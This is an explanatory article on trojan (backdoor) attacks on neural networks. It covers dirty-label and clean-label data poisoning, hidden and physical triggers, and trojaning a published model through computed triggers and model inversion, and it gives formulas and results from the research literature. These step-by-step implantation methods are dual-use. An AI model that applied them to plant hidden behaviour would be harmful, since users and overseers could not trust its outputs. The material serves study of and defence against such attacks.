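# Trojan attacks on neural networks: how hidden behaviour is implanted, found and removed

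## What is a trojaned neural network?

A trojaned neural network is one that someone has deliberately given a hidden behaviour. It works normally until its input contains a secret trigger, such as a certain phrase in a text, and then it produces an output that the attacker chose in advance. Researchers use "trojan" and "backdoor" interchangeably for the hidden behaviour (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, in the survey *Backdoor Learning*). In the standard example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019), a traffic-sign recognition system reads a stop sign as a speed limit whenever a small sticker is on it.

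The danger comes from how people obtain these networks. Training a large network can take weeks of computing, so many users rent the training from a cloud company or download a model that a stranger has published. Many also gather their training data from the open web. Each of these practices lets someone else influence what the network does.

### Networks, weights and training

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes: a photo to "stop sign" or "speed limit", for instance. A neural network does this with layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function φ. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, illustrate this with a network small enough to write out in full. It has two inputs x₁ and x₂, two neurons in the middle and one output o:

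h₁ = φ(w₁₁x₁ + w₂₁x₂)

h₂ = φ(w₁₂x₁ + w₂₂x₂)

o = φ(u₁h₁ + u₂h₂)

The w's and u's are the weights, and h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the middle neurons for a given input. A common choice of φ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A real image classifier has the same structure, with millions of weights and one output per class, and it predicts the class with the highest output.

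Training sets the weights. The developer collects pairs (x, y) of inputs and their correct labels, and chooses a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the label. An algorithm then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this until the loss stops falling. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and it is very hard to predict from them what the network will do. After training, the developer measures accuracy on a validation set, which contains labelled examples not used in training.

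Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from the weights of an existing model, usually with a smaller dataset and for a new task. It takes less computation because the existing weights already detect many of the features the new task needs, such as edges in images. Sometimes the developer retrains only the last few layers.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is also a network of this sort. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. It adds one token to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model in stages. Pretraining on enormous amounts of text teaches it to predict the next token. Instruction tuning on sample requests and good answers then teaches it to respond to users, and a further stage often adjusts it towards the answers that human raters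 prefer. Attackers can tamper with any of these stages, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence-research programme on detecting trojans.

### Two aims in one objective

The attacker wants normal output on clean inputs (those without the trigger) and the target output on triggered ones. Write f(x) for the network's output on x, T(x) for the input x with the trigger added, t for the target output and ℓ for the loss. The attacker then looks for weights that make this sum small:

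average of ℓ(f(x), y) over clean pairs (x, y) + λ × average of ℓ(f(T(x)), t) over triggered pairs (T(x), t)

The first term represents ordinary training and the second represents the trojan. The positive number λ sets the second term's weight relative to the first. Li and colleagues add a third term for how easily an inspector could spot the altered examples, which matters when someone may check the attacker's data.

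An attacker who can only add examples to the training set can still make ordinary training minimise this sum. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, meaning the attacker added them with the trigger in the input and t as the label. The poisoning rate is then 1%. Ordinary training averages the loss over all 10,000 examples, so the average loss on clean examples has a weight of 0.99 and the average loss on triggered examples has a weight of 0.01. Dividing by 0.99 gives the objective above with λ = 1/99, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

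To explain how one network can serve both aims, Gu and colleagues start from an imaginary design in which one network does the real task, another detects the trigger, and a final layer lets the second override the first. The user normally fixes the architecture (the arrangement of layers and neurons), so the attacker has to get the same effect from the weights alone. The small network above shows that this can work. Let x₁ be how closely a photo resembles a stop sign, from 0 to 1, and let x₂ be the brightness of one corner pixel that is dark, with value 0, in every ordinary photo. Let the first weights give h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and let an output above 0.5 mean "stop sign" and any other output mean "speed limit". A clean network might compute o = φ(h₁), and a trojaned one that differs in a single weight might compute o = φ(h₁ − 5h₂). For an ordinary photo with x₁ = 0.9, both give 0.9. If the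 corner pixel is set to 1, the clean network still gives 0.9, but the trojaned one gives φ(−4.1) = 0, which means "speed limit".

A trojan can make a network perform a different task, not just output one fixed class. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) treat a trojan as a second task that shares the network with the main one. They built a model that counts the faces in a photo but identifies particular people when the trigger is present. They also note that a trigger that already occurs in ordinary inputs must be rare, because the two tasks require different outputs on those inputs and the network cannot otherwise be accurate at both.

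### Measuring a trojan

Each aim has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model handles correctly. A classifier that gets 9,900 of 10,000 clean images right has a clean accuracy of 99%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that yield the target output. If the attacker adds the trigger to 1,000 images and the network puts 980 of them in the target class, the rate is 98%.

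Those 1,000 images must not include any that truly belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, about 100 of 1,000 random images would belong to it, so a perfect network with no trojan would score about 10%.

Clean accuracy means little without an honest network to compare it with. Liu, Xie and Srivastava trained ten trojaned networks to read handwritten digits, using as triggers images of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts. An honest network of the same design reached 97.97% on clean digits, and the trojaned ones averaged 97.77%. The printed 4s produced the attacker's chosen label 99.2% of the time. (For one of the ten networks the chosen label was 4, which is simply the right answer, so a strict count would leave that one out.)

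Trojaned networks do not always perform this well on clean inputs. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trojaned speech-recognition models so that one person's natural voice is the trigger. With Whisper-medium, an openly available transcription model, the attack succeeded on an average of 90.2% of the target speaker's recordings and misfired on 1.7% of other people's. But the word error rate on one benchmark of ordinary speech rose from 6.69% to 13.24%, which a user who still had the original model could notice. On a second model, Parakeet, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time, and the error rate on the same benchmark rose only from 9.2% to 10.29%. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) defines an attack as successful if the trojaned network's loss on clean inputs and its loss on triggered inputs are both of the same order as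 an untrojaned network's loss on clean inputs, or lower.

### Why a validation test does not find it

A careful user tests a new network on a validation set and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. This measures only the error on clean inputs, the first term of the attacker's objective, which the attacker has already made small. The validation set contains no triggered inputs, so it doesn't test the second term. In the toy network, the weight of −5 multiplies zero on every clean photo, so no number of clean photos would distinguish the trojaned network from one without the trojan.

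The user could try to guess the trigger. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size used in the standard set of handwritten digits, a black-and-white pattern of four by four pixels has 65,536 possible forms and 625 possible positions, or about 41 million combinations. The user would have to try each one on several images. The attacker could also use a colour, a larger shape or a faint change to the whole picture.

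If the trigger occurs naturally, a validation set may happen to contain it, but ten such inputs among 10,000 would lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A drop that small is hard to tell apart from the ordinary mistakes every network makes. Liu, Xie and Srivastava note that the buyer of a network, unlike someone testing a suspect computer chip, has no clean reference copy to compare it with.

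### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

Adversarial examples can look much like trojans from the outside. They are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an honestly trained network misclassifies them. The attacker searches for the alteration after training and leaves the weights alone. In some cases, a single alteration works on many different images. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in honest models, whereas someone implants a trojan deliberately. With an honestly trained twin of the network, a user could tell which of the two they were looking at, because a trojan's trigger would normally have no special effect on the twin.

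Users rarely have a clean twin of a network to compare it with, which makes it hard to tell a trojan from an ordinary weakness to adversarial examples. Reese and colleagues report that in the TrojAI programme, a patch that caused strong misclassification could be a sign of either, and plain errors by badly trained networks added to the false alarms. The organisers tried to make their test models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that the trojans would stand out, but false positives remained a problem.

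An attacker can fool an honest network without a trojan, but a trojan gives the attacker more choice of trigger and behaviour. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov concede that a trojan triggered by a pixel pattern does what a universal adversarial alteration does, and that the attacker has to tamper with the model as well as the input. But the trigger can also be something that occurs naturally, such as a name in a film review, so that nobody has to alter the input, and the hidden behaviour can be a different task from the one the network was built for. Gu and colleagues also expect trojans to remain a threat even if adversarial examples are eliminated, because people build networks to treat inputs with particular properties differently. That seems right, at least for triggers that look like ordinary features of the input.

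Poisoning is a broader term than trojan. Much of the earlier research on poisoning concerned attackers who corrupt training data to make a model perform worse in general. This damage shows up on clean inputs, so a validation test can catch it. A trojan attacker may also use poisoned data, but tries to keep the model's accuracy on clean inputs unchanged.

### Where the attacker can stand

An attacker's options depend on which part of the process they control. Someone who only supplies data can do no more than plant examples in it. The user still runs the training and can inspect the dataset, retrain, or examine the trained model.

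A company that trains the network for the user has far more freedom. It can add data, change the training settings or set weights by hand, as long as it returns a network with the agreed architecture and acceptable accuracy. The user can then work only on the finished model, for example by fine-tuning it on trusted data.

An attacker can also alter a finished model and publish the copy. Users who download the weights can still inspect and modify them, but those who reach the model only through a company's online interface can do little more than filter their inputs. According to Li and colleagues, the more control the attacker has in these cases, the less the defender has.

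Altering the surrounding code does not fit that pattern. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied an attacker who changes only the part of a shared software library that computes the loss. The victim trains on clean data, on trusted machines, and the altered code creates triggered examples during training, so inspecting the dataset reveals nothing. The attacker has no access to the data or the resulting model and so cannot find a good λ by trial and error. Instead, the altered code has to work out the balance between the two tasks during training. According to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), this kind of attack reaches the widest range of victims, since many projects share the same low-level code. A reviewer could find the change in the source code, but when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three popular libraries in 2020, the automated tests checked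 only the shape of the loss, not its value.

### Origins

Geigel (2013) published a proof of concept for a neural network trojan, made with a compromised dataset and modified code. The weights encoded a malicious payload alongside the data for the network's normal task, and one specific input caused the system to interpret that data as the payload. Geigel's later doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Learning Trojan*, implies that the attacker in the earlier work controlled most of the environment. Krčo and colleagues credit Geigel with the first hidden trojan in a neural network, while Li and colleagues give Gu and colleagues priority for deep learning. Both claims can hold if one distinguishes a network that carries a malicious program from one whose own answers are the attack. The second meaning is the usual one today, and it took hold with three works of 2017 and 2018. In *BadNets* (2017), a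 malicious trainer plants the trojan. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the attacker only needs to plant a few training examples. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018; technical report 2017) describes how to alter a finished model without its training data.

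## How does poisoned training data implant a trojan?

The simplest way to implant a trojan is to add triggered images with wrong labels to the training set and then train as usual. Gu and colleagues picked training images at random, copied them, stamped the trigger on each copy and changed the copy's label to the target output. They trained the network on the originals and copies together. When training did not converge, they also adjusted settings such as the step size, as a malicious trainer could.

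Researchers call this a dirty-label attack because anyone who looked at the poisoned examples could see the labels are wrong. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) describe dirty-label poisoning as the most widely adopted model for evaluating trojan attacks on neural networks. In *ARCGEN*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared trojan detectors on networks with this kind of trojan.

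### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues started with the standard set of handwritten digits, on which a network trained on clean data was 99.5% accurate. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, after they had checked that this pixel was dark in every clean image. They ran the attack for all 90 pairs of a digit and a different digit that the network was meant to mistake it for.

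It worked every time. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and in some cases 0.05 points below it. On triggered digits, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. (The worst case was a 1 that it should have read as a 5.)

They also trained a network to read every triggered digit as the next one up, so that a triggered 3 becomes a 4. This is harder to learn, since the network must still recognise the digit before it can give the intended wrong answer. On average, the network misread 0.48% of clean digits, against 0.50% for the network trained without poisoned data, and failed to give the next digit up for 0.56% of triggered ones.

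In Gu and colleagues' experiments, raising the share of poisoned examples reduced the error on triggered digits but increased the error on clean ones. They report that a rate of 10% was enough, but they had little reason to look for the minimum, because an attacker who runs the training can add as many poisoned examples as they like. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos in ten classes, and found it very effective at a far lower rate of 0.15%, or about 75 poisoned examples among 50,000.

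### Traffic signs

The second experiment used a system that finds and classifies traffic signs in photos taken from a car. The dataset held 8,612 images of US signs, classed as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Gu and colleagues tried three stickers as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The dataset records where the sign is in each photo, so they could add the sticker digitally and scale it to the sign, but they couldn't tilt it to match the sign's angle. For each sticker, they trained a network to classify stop signs with that sticker as speed-limit signs.

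| Accuracy or success rate (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| All clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues call the average clean accuracy comparable to the honest network's, which is fair for the yellow square and the flower. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell more than the averages show, and with the bomb sticker it fell by 12 points. A user who checked each class separately and knew roughly how accurate an honest network could be would have had a reason to reject the bomb-sticker network.

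In another version of the attack, any wrong label counted as a success. The trojaned network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with a yellow square sticker. The network trained without poisoned data correctly classified 82.0% of signs with the same sticker, 8 points below its accuracy on clean signs, so the sticker alone causes a few of the trojaned network's mistakes and the trojan causes most of them.

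They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign in the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A test on one sign shows that a trigger learned from edited images can work in the physical world, but not how often it would.

### Why training learns the trigger

The toy network in the previous section had a weight of −5 on a corner pixel. A classifier with two inputs is enough to show how ordinary training arrives at a weight like that. Let x₁ be 1 for a photo of a stop sign and −1 for a photo of a speed-limit sign. Let x₂ be the brightness of a corner pixel, which is 0 in every clean photo and 1 when the trigger is present. The classifier computes the score

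s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers "stop sign" if s is positive and "speed limit" if s is negative. Write the label as y = 1 for a stop sign and y = −1 for a speed limit, and let p be the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(ys))

The usual loss for such a classifier is −log(1 − p). With this loss, each training step changes w₁ in proportion to the average of y·p·x₁ over all training examples, and w₂ in proportion to the average of y·p·x₂.

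Every clean photo has x₂ = 0, so only poisoned examples change w₂. A poisoned example is a stop sign with the trigger and the label "speed limit", so x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and y = −1. Training on it lowers both w₁ and w₂, but the clean photos push w₁ up.

Suppose there are 990 clean photos and 10 poisoned ones, and both weights start at zero. At first p is 0.5 for every example. The clean photos outweigh the poisoned ones, so w₁ rises fast while w₂ barely moves. By the time w₁ reaches 3, p has fallen to about 0.05 for a clean photo. It has risen to about 0.95 for a poisoned one, because the classifier now scores the image strongly as a stop sign but it is labelled as a speed-limit sign. Each poisoned example therefore pushes about 20 times as hard as a clean one, and w₂ keeps falling until w₁ + w₂ is negative. With w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −8, for instance, a clean stop sign scores 5, a clean speed-limit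 sign scores −5 and a triggered stop sign scores −3. All three scores match the training labels, so the two aims don't conflict.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines the memorisation capacity of a class of models as, roughly, the number of extra sets of inputs that a correct classifier can memorise without changing its answers on clean data. If inputs consist of d numbers and the clean data fill only s dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s. In the toy example, d is 2 and the clean photos all lie on the line x₂ = 0, so the capacity is at least 1. A later treatment, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), includes the two main consequences, that a poisoning attack exists if the capacity for sets of triggered inputs is above zero and that none exists if it is zero. The capacity can be zero, for example with some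 linear classifiers on data that fill a convex region. Digit images leave room for a trigger because they have a corner that is always dark.

A real network has no single weight set aside for the trigger, but Gu and colleagues found that some filters in the first layer of their trojaned digit networks appeared to respond only to the trigger. Filters are small grids of weights that the network slides across the picture to detect simple shapes. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters in their first layer, perhaps because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build its detector over several layers. In the last filter layer, three groups of neurons were active when the sticker was present and inactive otherwise, while the other neurons behaved the same either way. The same neurons also fired after retraining on Swedish signs. The comparison uses activations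 averaged over many images, so it doesn't establish that these neurons are inactive on every clean photo, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network had learned a separate trigger detector.

### Fewer examples and fainter triggers

Chen and colleagues studied a weaker attacker, who plants examples without seeing the model or the rest of the training data. They attacked a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Trained without the planted examples, the system was 97.83% accurate. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability above 0.85.

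In the smallest attack, the trigger was one photo of a face. The attackers made five copies, added random noise of up to 5 brightness levels out of 255, and labelled them as another person. In each of ten repetitions, the network trained on these copies identified the original photo and all 20 new noisy copies as that person. Five examples were enough because the trigger was essentially a single picture. An attack that lets anyone pass as the target person needs more examples, because the network has to learn a pattern that works on any face.

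One such pattern covers the whole image faintly. Chen and colleagues mixed a pattern k into an image x with the formula

αk + (1 − α)x

where α is the strength of the pattern. With α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120. The attacker can use a small α for the poisoned examples, which someone may inspect, and a larger one at the time of the attack. With a pattern of random noise and 115 poisoned examples at α = 0.2, the attack succeeded 53.7% of the time at the same strength and 97.4% of the time at α = 0.5. The toy classifier behaves in the same way: the trigger adds w₂x₂ to the score, so a brighter trigger pixel has a larger effect even though the weight stays the same.

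The choice of pattern also affects how visible the change is. At α = 0.2, a Hello Kitty cartoon was plainly visible on the face, while the noise was hard to notice. But the cartoon still worked when it was much fainter in training. With 115 training examples at α = 0.02, the attack succeeded 83.0% of the time when the attacker later used α = 0.2.

Chen and colleagues also pasted pictures of glasses onto faces. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned examples gave a success rate of around 90%. The rate stayed above 90% when they faded the sunglasses to α = 0.2 in the training images and used them at full strength in the attack. Faded black-framed reading glasses were much harder for the network to learn, and 57 examples with the large version gave a success rate of only 7.25%. They suggest this is probably because the sunglasses cover more of the face. With 577 examples, still about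 0.1% of the training set, every pair they tried worked more than 90% of the time.

Fading the pattern does not hide the incorrect labels. The dataset averages roughly 470 images per person, so 115 poisoned examples would make up about a fifth of the pictures labelled as a typical target person. Those examples would show other people's faces, and anyone who looked through the pictures would notice.

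### Poisoned examples with correct labels

Even a crude filter can expose wrong labels. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 poisoned images, and a person inspecting those would see that something was wrong. In a clean-label attack every label looks right, so there is much less for this kind of check to detect, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also points out.

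The obvious clean-label attack, stamping the trigger only on images that really belong to the target class, mostly failed when Turner and colleagues tried it. Even when they stamped a quarter of the target class's images, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

If the attacker stamps the trigger on a genuine speed-limit sign in the toy classifier, x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1 and y = −1. When w₁ has reached 3 and w₂ is still near zero, p for this example is only about 0.05, because x₁ already gives the right answer. The example therefore barely moves w₂, and the classifier never learns to depend on the trigger.

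Turner and colleagues solved this by making the poisoned images hard to classify. They used a separate classifier to search for a small change to each image that would raise the classifier's loss on the correct label as much as possible. Adversarial examples are made the same way, but here the altered images go into the training set. They then added the trigger and kept the true label. They limited the size of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares) to 300, which is about 5 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. The images they inspected still matched their labels. In the toy classifier, this amounts to moving x₁ from −1 to, say, 0.5. With w₁ at 3, p for the poisoned example rises from 0.05 to 0.82, so training on it now changes w₂ a lot.

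With 75 such images, 0.15% of the training set, the success rate was above 50% for half of the classes. The test accuracy did not visibly change. (It did when they poisoned the whole target class. The network then relied on the trigger completely and got every clean image of that class wrong.)

The original trigger was a black-and-white pattern in one corner, which is easy to see, and many developers randomly crop and flip their training images, which can remove or move it. Turner and colleagues made the pattern fainter and repeated it in all four corners. These changes raised the number of poisoned images needed to at least 300, or 0.6% of the training set. Wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, using the full-strength pattern on the trained network worked almost always.

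They also tested their explanation of why the network learns the trigger. During training, the loss on the poisoned images was about as low as on clean ones, and often lower. The loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout. This is good evidence that the network was classifying these images by the trigger and had not learned to recognise what they showed. In a second experiment, adding a little random noise to the poisoned images improved the attack, but adding a lot ruined it. Apparently, a network that learns the trigger from images with hardly anything else in them doesn't learn to rely on it when an image clearly shows something else. Another way of making images hard to classify, using a generative network to blend them partly into another class, gave weaker results, possibly for the same reason, since the blended images tended to be blurry.

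Clean-label attacks usually need a higher poisoning rate than attacks with wrong labels and reach a lower success rate, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). In their main experiments, Turner and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and has similar data. A weaker version of the attack still worked when they prepared the images with a different architecture and dataset. *Narcissus* (2022) reduced these disadvantages with an attack that requires only representative examples of the target class and poisons just 0.05% of the training set.

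### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

Turner and colleagues' poisoned images still contain the trigger, so a defender who finds one of these images also learns what trigger to look for. An attacker can also leave the trigger out of the poisoned images, using a method that comes from an attack that is not a trojan in the sense used here.

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack meant to make a network misclassify one particular test image without altering that image. The attack has no trigger and is not meant to affect any other input. A retailer might use it to get one specific email from a competitor marked as spam. A trojan, in contrast, lets the attacker reuse the trigger on inputs that did not exist when the network was trained.

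The attack uses the difference between how an image looks and how a network represents it. Let f(x) be the activations in the layer just before the output, q the test image and b an ordinary image from the class that the attacker wants q to end up in. The attacker looks for a poisoned image z that makes

‖f(z) − f(q)‖² + β‖z − b‖²

as small as possible, where β sets how closely z must resemble b. The result looks like b to a person, who gives it b's label, but to the network it looks like q. If the victim now trains only the last layer, the boundary between the classes has to shift to put z on the side its label demands, and q goes with it. On a task of telling dogs from fish, a single poisoned image succeeded in all 1,099 trials and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points on average. That task was unusually favourable, as Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge, because the last layer had more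 weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801) and could fit every one of them.

The attack is much harder when the victim trains every layer. The network can then change how it represents z, so that z moves back among the images of its own class while q stays where it was. To reach a success rate of up to 60%, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images with a faint copy of q blended into them. Their networks started from existing weights, but *MetaPoison* (2020) later showed that clean-label poisoning can also work on networks trained from scratch.

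Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a trojan by replacing the one test image with triggered images in general. They take an image s from the class they want the network to misread and add the trigger to get T(s). Then they search for a z that makes

‖f(z) − f(T(s))‖²

small, while no pixel value of z differs by more than 16 out of 255 from an image of the target class. They repeat this with many images s and put the trigger in random places, so that the poisoned images end up close to triggered images as a group. The victim receives images that look like the target class, carry its label and show no trigger.

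In the main hidden-trigger experiment, the victim took an existing image network and retrained its last layer to tell two classes apart, using 800 clean images of the target class and 100 poisoned ones. The trigger covered less than 2% of the picture. A clean network classified 98.7% of the triggered images correctly, while the trojaned network classified 43.7% correctly. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.3% to 98.2%. In the same setting, BadNets-style poisoning, which uses visible triggers and wrong labels, reduced accuracy on triggered images to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack almost no less effective.

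The attack is weaker when the victim retrains more layers or when the triggered images can come from any class. With the same poisoned images, accuracy on triggered images rose from 50.4% to 64.6% when the victim retrained three layers instead of one. With 20 classes, where chance would be 5%, the model assigned 69.3% of triggered images from a single chosen class to the target class, but only 30.7% when the images could come from any class. A small set of poisoned images probably can't resemble triggered images from every class at once.

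Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that this version fails completely when a network is trained from scratch. Their attack targets the training steps instead of the representation. They alter images so that training on them pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on triggered images with wrong labels would. They also select which images to alter, and they retrain their own copy of the model along the way so that they can update the alterations as the weights change. They describe this as the first hidden-trigger attack that works on networks trained from scratch.

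### Ordinary objects as triggers

A digital trigger requires the attacker to edit the input before it reaches the network, which is difficult if the input comes from a camera at a door. A wearable object avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues tested two real pairs of glasses on five people. With the sunglasses, two of the five could pass as the target person every time after 40 poisoned examples, half of them real photos and half edited ones. The other three did not reach a 100% success rate even with 200 examples. The reading glasses worked less well, but with 80 poisoned examples the attack succeeded for each person from at least one of five camera angles.

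In a larger study, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues took 3,205 photos of ten volunteers with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. As in BadNets, they poisoned the training data, using photos of people wearing the object, labelled with the target person's name. The victim retrained the last two layers of an existing face recognition network on this data.

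When a quarter of the training photos were poisoned, six of the seven objects had success rates of 98% to 100% on VGG16, one of three architectures tested, and clean accuracy stayed at 98% or more. The earrings reached only 69%. Results were less consistent on the other architectures. On DenseNet, the white tape reached 81%, and the dot stickers lowered clean accuracy from 100% to 90%. All these success rates are slightly too high because they apparently include photos of the target person; a network without a trojan scores 10%.

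Wenger and colleagues attribute the earrings' failure to their position, since face recognition networks are most sensitive to the middle of the face and rely little on its edge. Raising the poisoning rate to 40% increased the earrings' success rate to about 80%, but clean accuracy dropped to 75%. An attacker therefore can't use just any object, and the other objects needed poisoning rates of 15% to 25%, far higher than those in the digital attacks. The dataset was so small, however, that a quarter of it is only about 140 photos. Wenger and colleagues also found that the attacker may not need photos of people wearing the object, because networks trained on photos with the object added digitally responded to people wearing the real one.

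Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, tested a way for defenders to identify the object that triggers a trojaned network, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, from the network itself. Their method's top five guesses included the right object 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search.

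## How can a finished model be trojaned without its training data?

The attacks in the previous section all require poisoned examples in the training data, so someone who has only a finished network can't use them directly. Developers often publish a network's weights but keep its training data private. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu et al., 2018) describes an attack for this situation. The attacker downloads a network and can read and change all of its weights, but has none of the data used to train or test it. The attacker then republishes an altered copy.

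The attacker first computes a trigger that strongly activates a neuron inside the network. They then use the network itself to make stand-ins for the missing training data. Finally, they retrain the later layers so that activating the neuron leads to the target output.

### Computing the trigger

An attacker who poisons the training data can pick almost any trigger, because the model learns to detect it during training. Liu and colleagues instead pick an existing neuron and search for a pattern that activates it. The attacker chooses only the trigger's position and shape, such as a small square or the outline of the Apple logo, and the search sets the pixel values.

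Let a(x) be the neuron's activation for an input x, and let v be the value the attacker wants it to reach. The search tries to minimise the cost

(v − a(x))²

If the attacker uses several neurons, the cost is the sum of these terms. The pixels inside the shape start at random values and all others start at zero. The search then uses gradient descent, the same procedure that adjusts the weights in training, but here it adjusts pixels and leaves the weights alone:

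x ← x − η · M ∘ (∂cost/∂x)

The last factor is how fast the cost changes with each pixel, and η is the step size. M is a grid with a 1 for every pixel inside the shape and a 0 for every pixel outside it, and ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so the pixels outside the shape stay at zero. The search ends when the cost is low enough or after a fixed number of steps. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, the plain logo produces an activation of 0.1 and the computed one produces 10. They had set v to 100, but 10 was enough for the attack.

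Some neurons hardly respond however long the search runs, because their connections to neighbouring layers are weak. To avoid them, the attacker looks at the weights Wⱼₜ from each neuron j in the preceding layer to each candidate neuron t, and picks the t with the largest

Σⱼ |Wⱼₜ|

This rule uses only one layer of connections, which may not lead back to the part of the image where the trigger will be. Liu and colleagues found that it worked well enough in practice. In a face recognition network, they used it to pick a neuron whose activation the search could raise from 0 to 107, while a randomly chosen neuron stayed at 0. After the remaining steps, the first neuron's trigger succeeded on 91.6% of photos of people the network had been trained to recognise, compared with 47.4% for the second neuron's. Clean accuracy was 71.7% with the first and 57.3% with the second. The difference is large,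 although the comparison covers only two neurons.

### Rebuilding training data

A network retrained only on triggered images could learn to give the target output for every input. To prevent this, the attacker also needs clean examples with the right labels. Liu and colleagues make these by model inversion, which means searching for an input that produces a given output.

The attacker uses the same gradient descent, but lets it change every pixel and targets an output instead of the inner neuron. If oₖ(x) is the probability that the network assigns to person k, the search minimises (1 − oₖ(x))². For faces, it starts from the average of many public face photos. In the illustration, the network assigns this average face a probability of 0.1 of being person k, and the search raises that probability to 1. The attacker repeats this for every person the network can recognise.

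The finished image usually looks nothing like the person, but the network already classifies it as that person with high confidence. Retraining on the image with the same label discourages weight changes that would disturb how the network recognises that person.

Raw images from this search contain many sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, which the network could mistake for useful features during retraining. At each step, the attacker therefore replaces the image x with a smoother image y that minimises

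½ Σₙ (xₙ − yₙ)² + λ Σᵢⱼ √((yᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − yᵢ,ⱼ)² + (yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − yᵢ,ⱼ)²)

The first sum keeps y close to x. The second, called the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and λ sets the balance between the two. In one test on faces, clean accuracy after the attack was 71.4% with this smoothing and 69.7% without it. The attack's success rate barely changed.

### Retraining the later layers

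Each stand-in image gives two training examples, the plain image with its own label and a copy with the trigger, labelled with the target output. The attacker retrains only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output. This takes much less computation than retraining the whole network and leaves the neuron's response to the trigger unchanged, since that depends on the earlier layers.

Retraining increases the weight between the chosen neuron and the target output, from 0.5 to 1 in Liu and colleagues' illustration. But the neuron may also respond to some clean images, so the network would start to misclassify other people as the target unless other weights fell to compensate.

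An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the target person's output is wh + r, where h is the chosen neuron's activation, w is the weight on it and r is the contribution of all the other neurons. Suppose the output for the person actually in the photo is always 7. A triggered photo of someone who doesn't resemble the target has h = 10 and r = 1. With w = 0.5 the target's output is 6, so the trigger fails, and with w = 1 it is 11, so the trigger works. A clean photo of someone who does resemble the target has h = 2 and r = 5.5. Raising w from 0.5 to 1 raises the target's output from 6.5 to 7.5, so the network now misidentifies the person. If the other weights into the target's output are cut by a fifth, r becomes 4.4 and the output falls to 6.4, so the network is right again. The same cut lowers the triggered photo's output only from 11 to 10.8, so the trigger still works.

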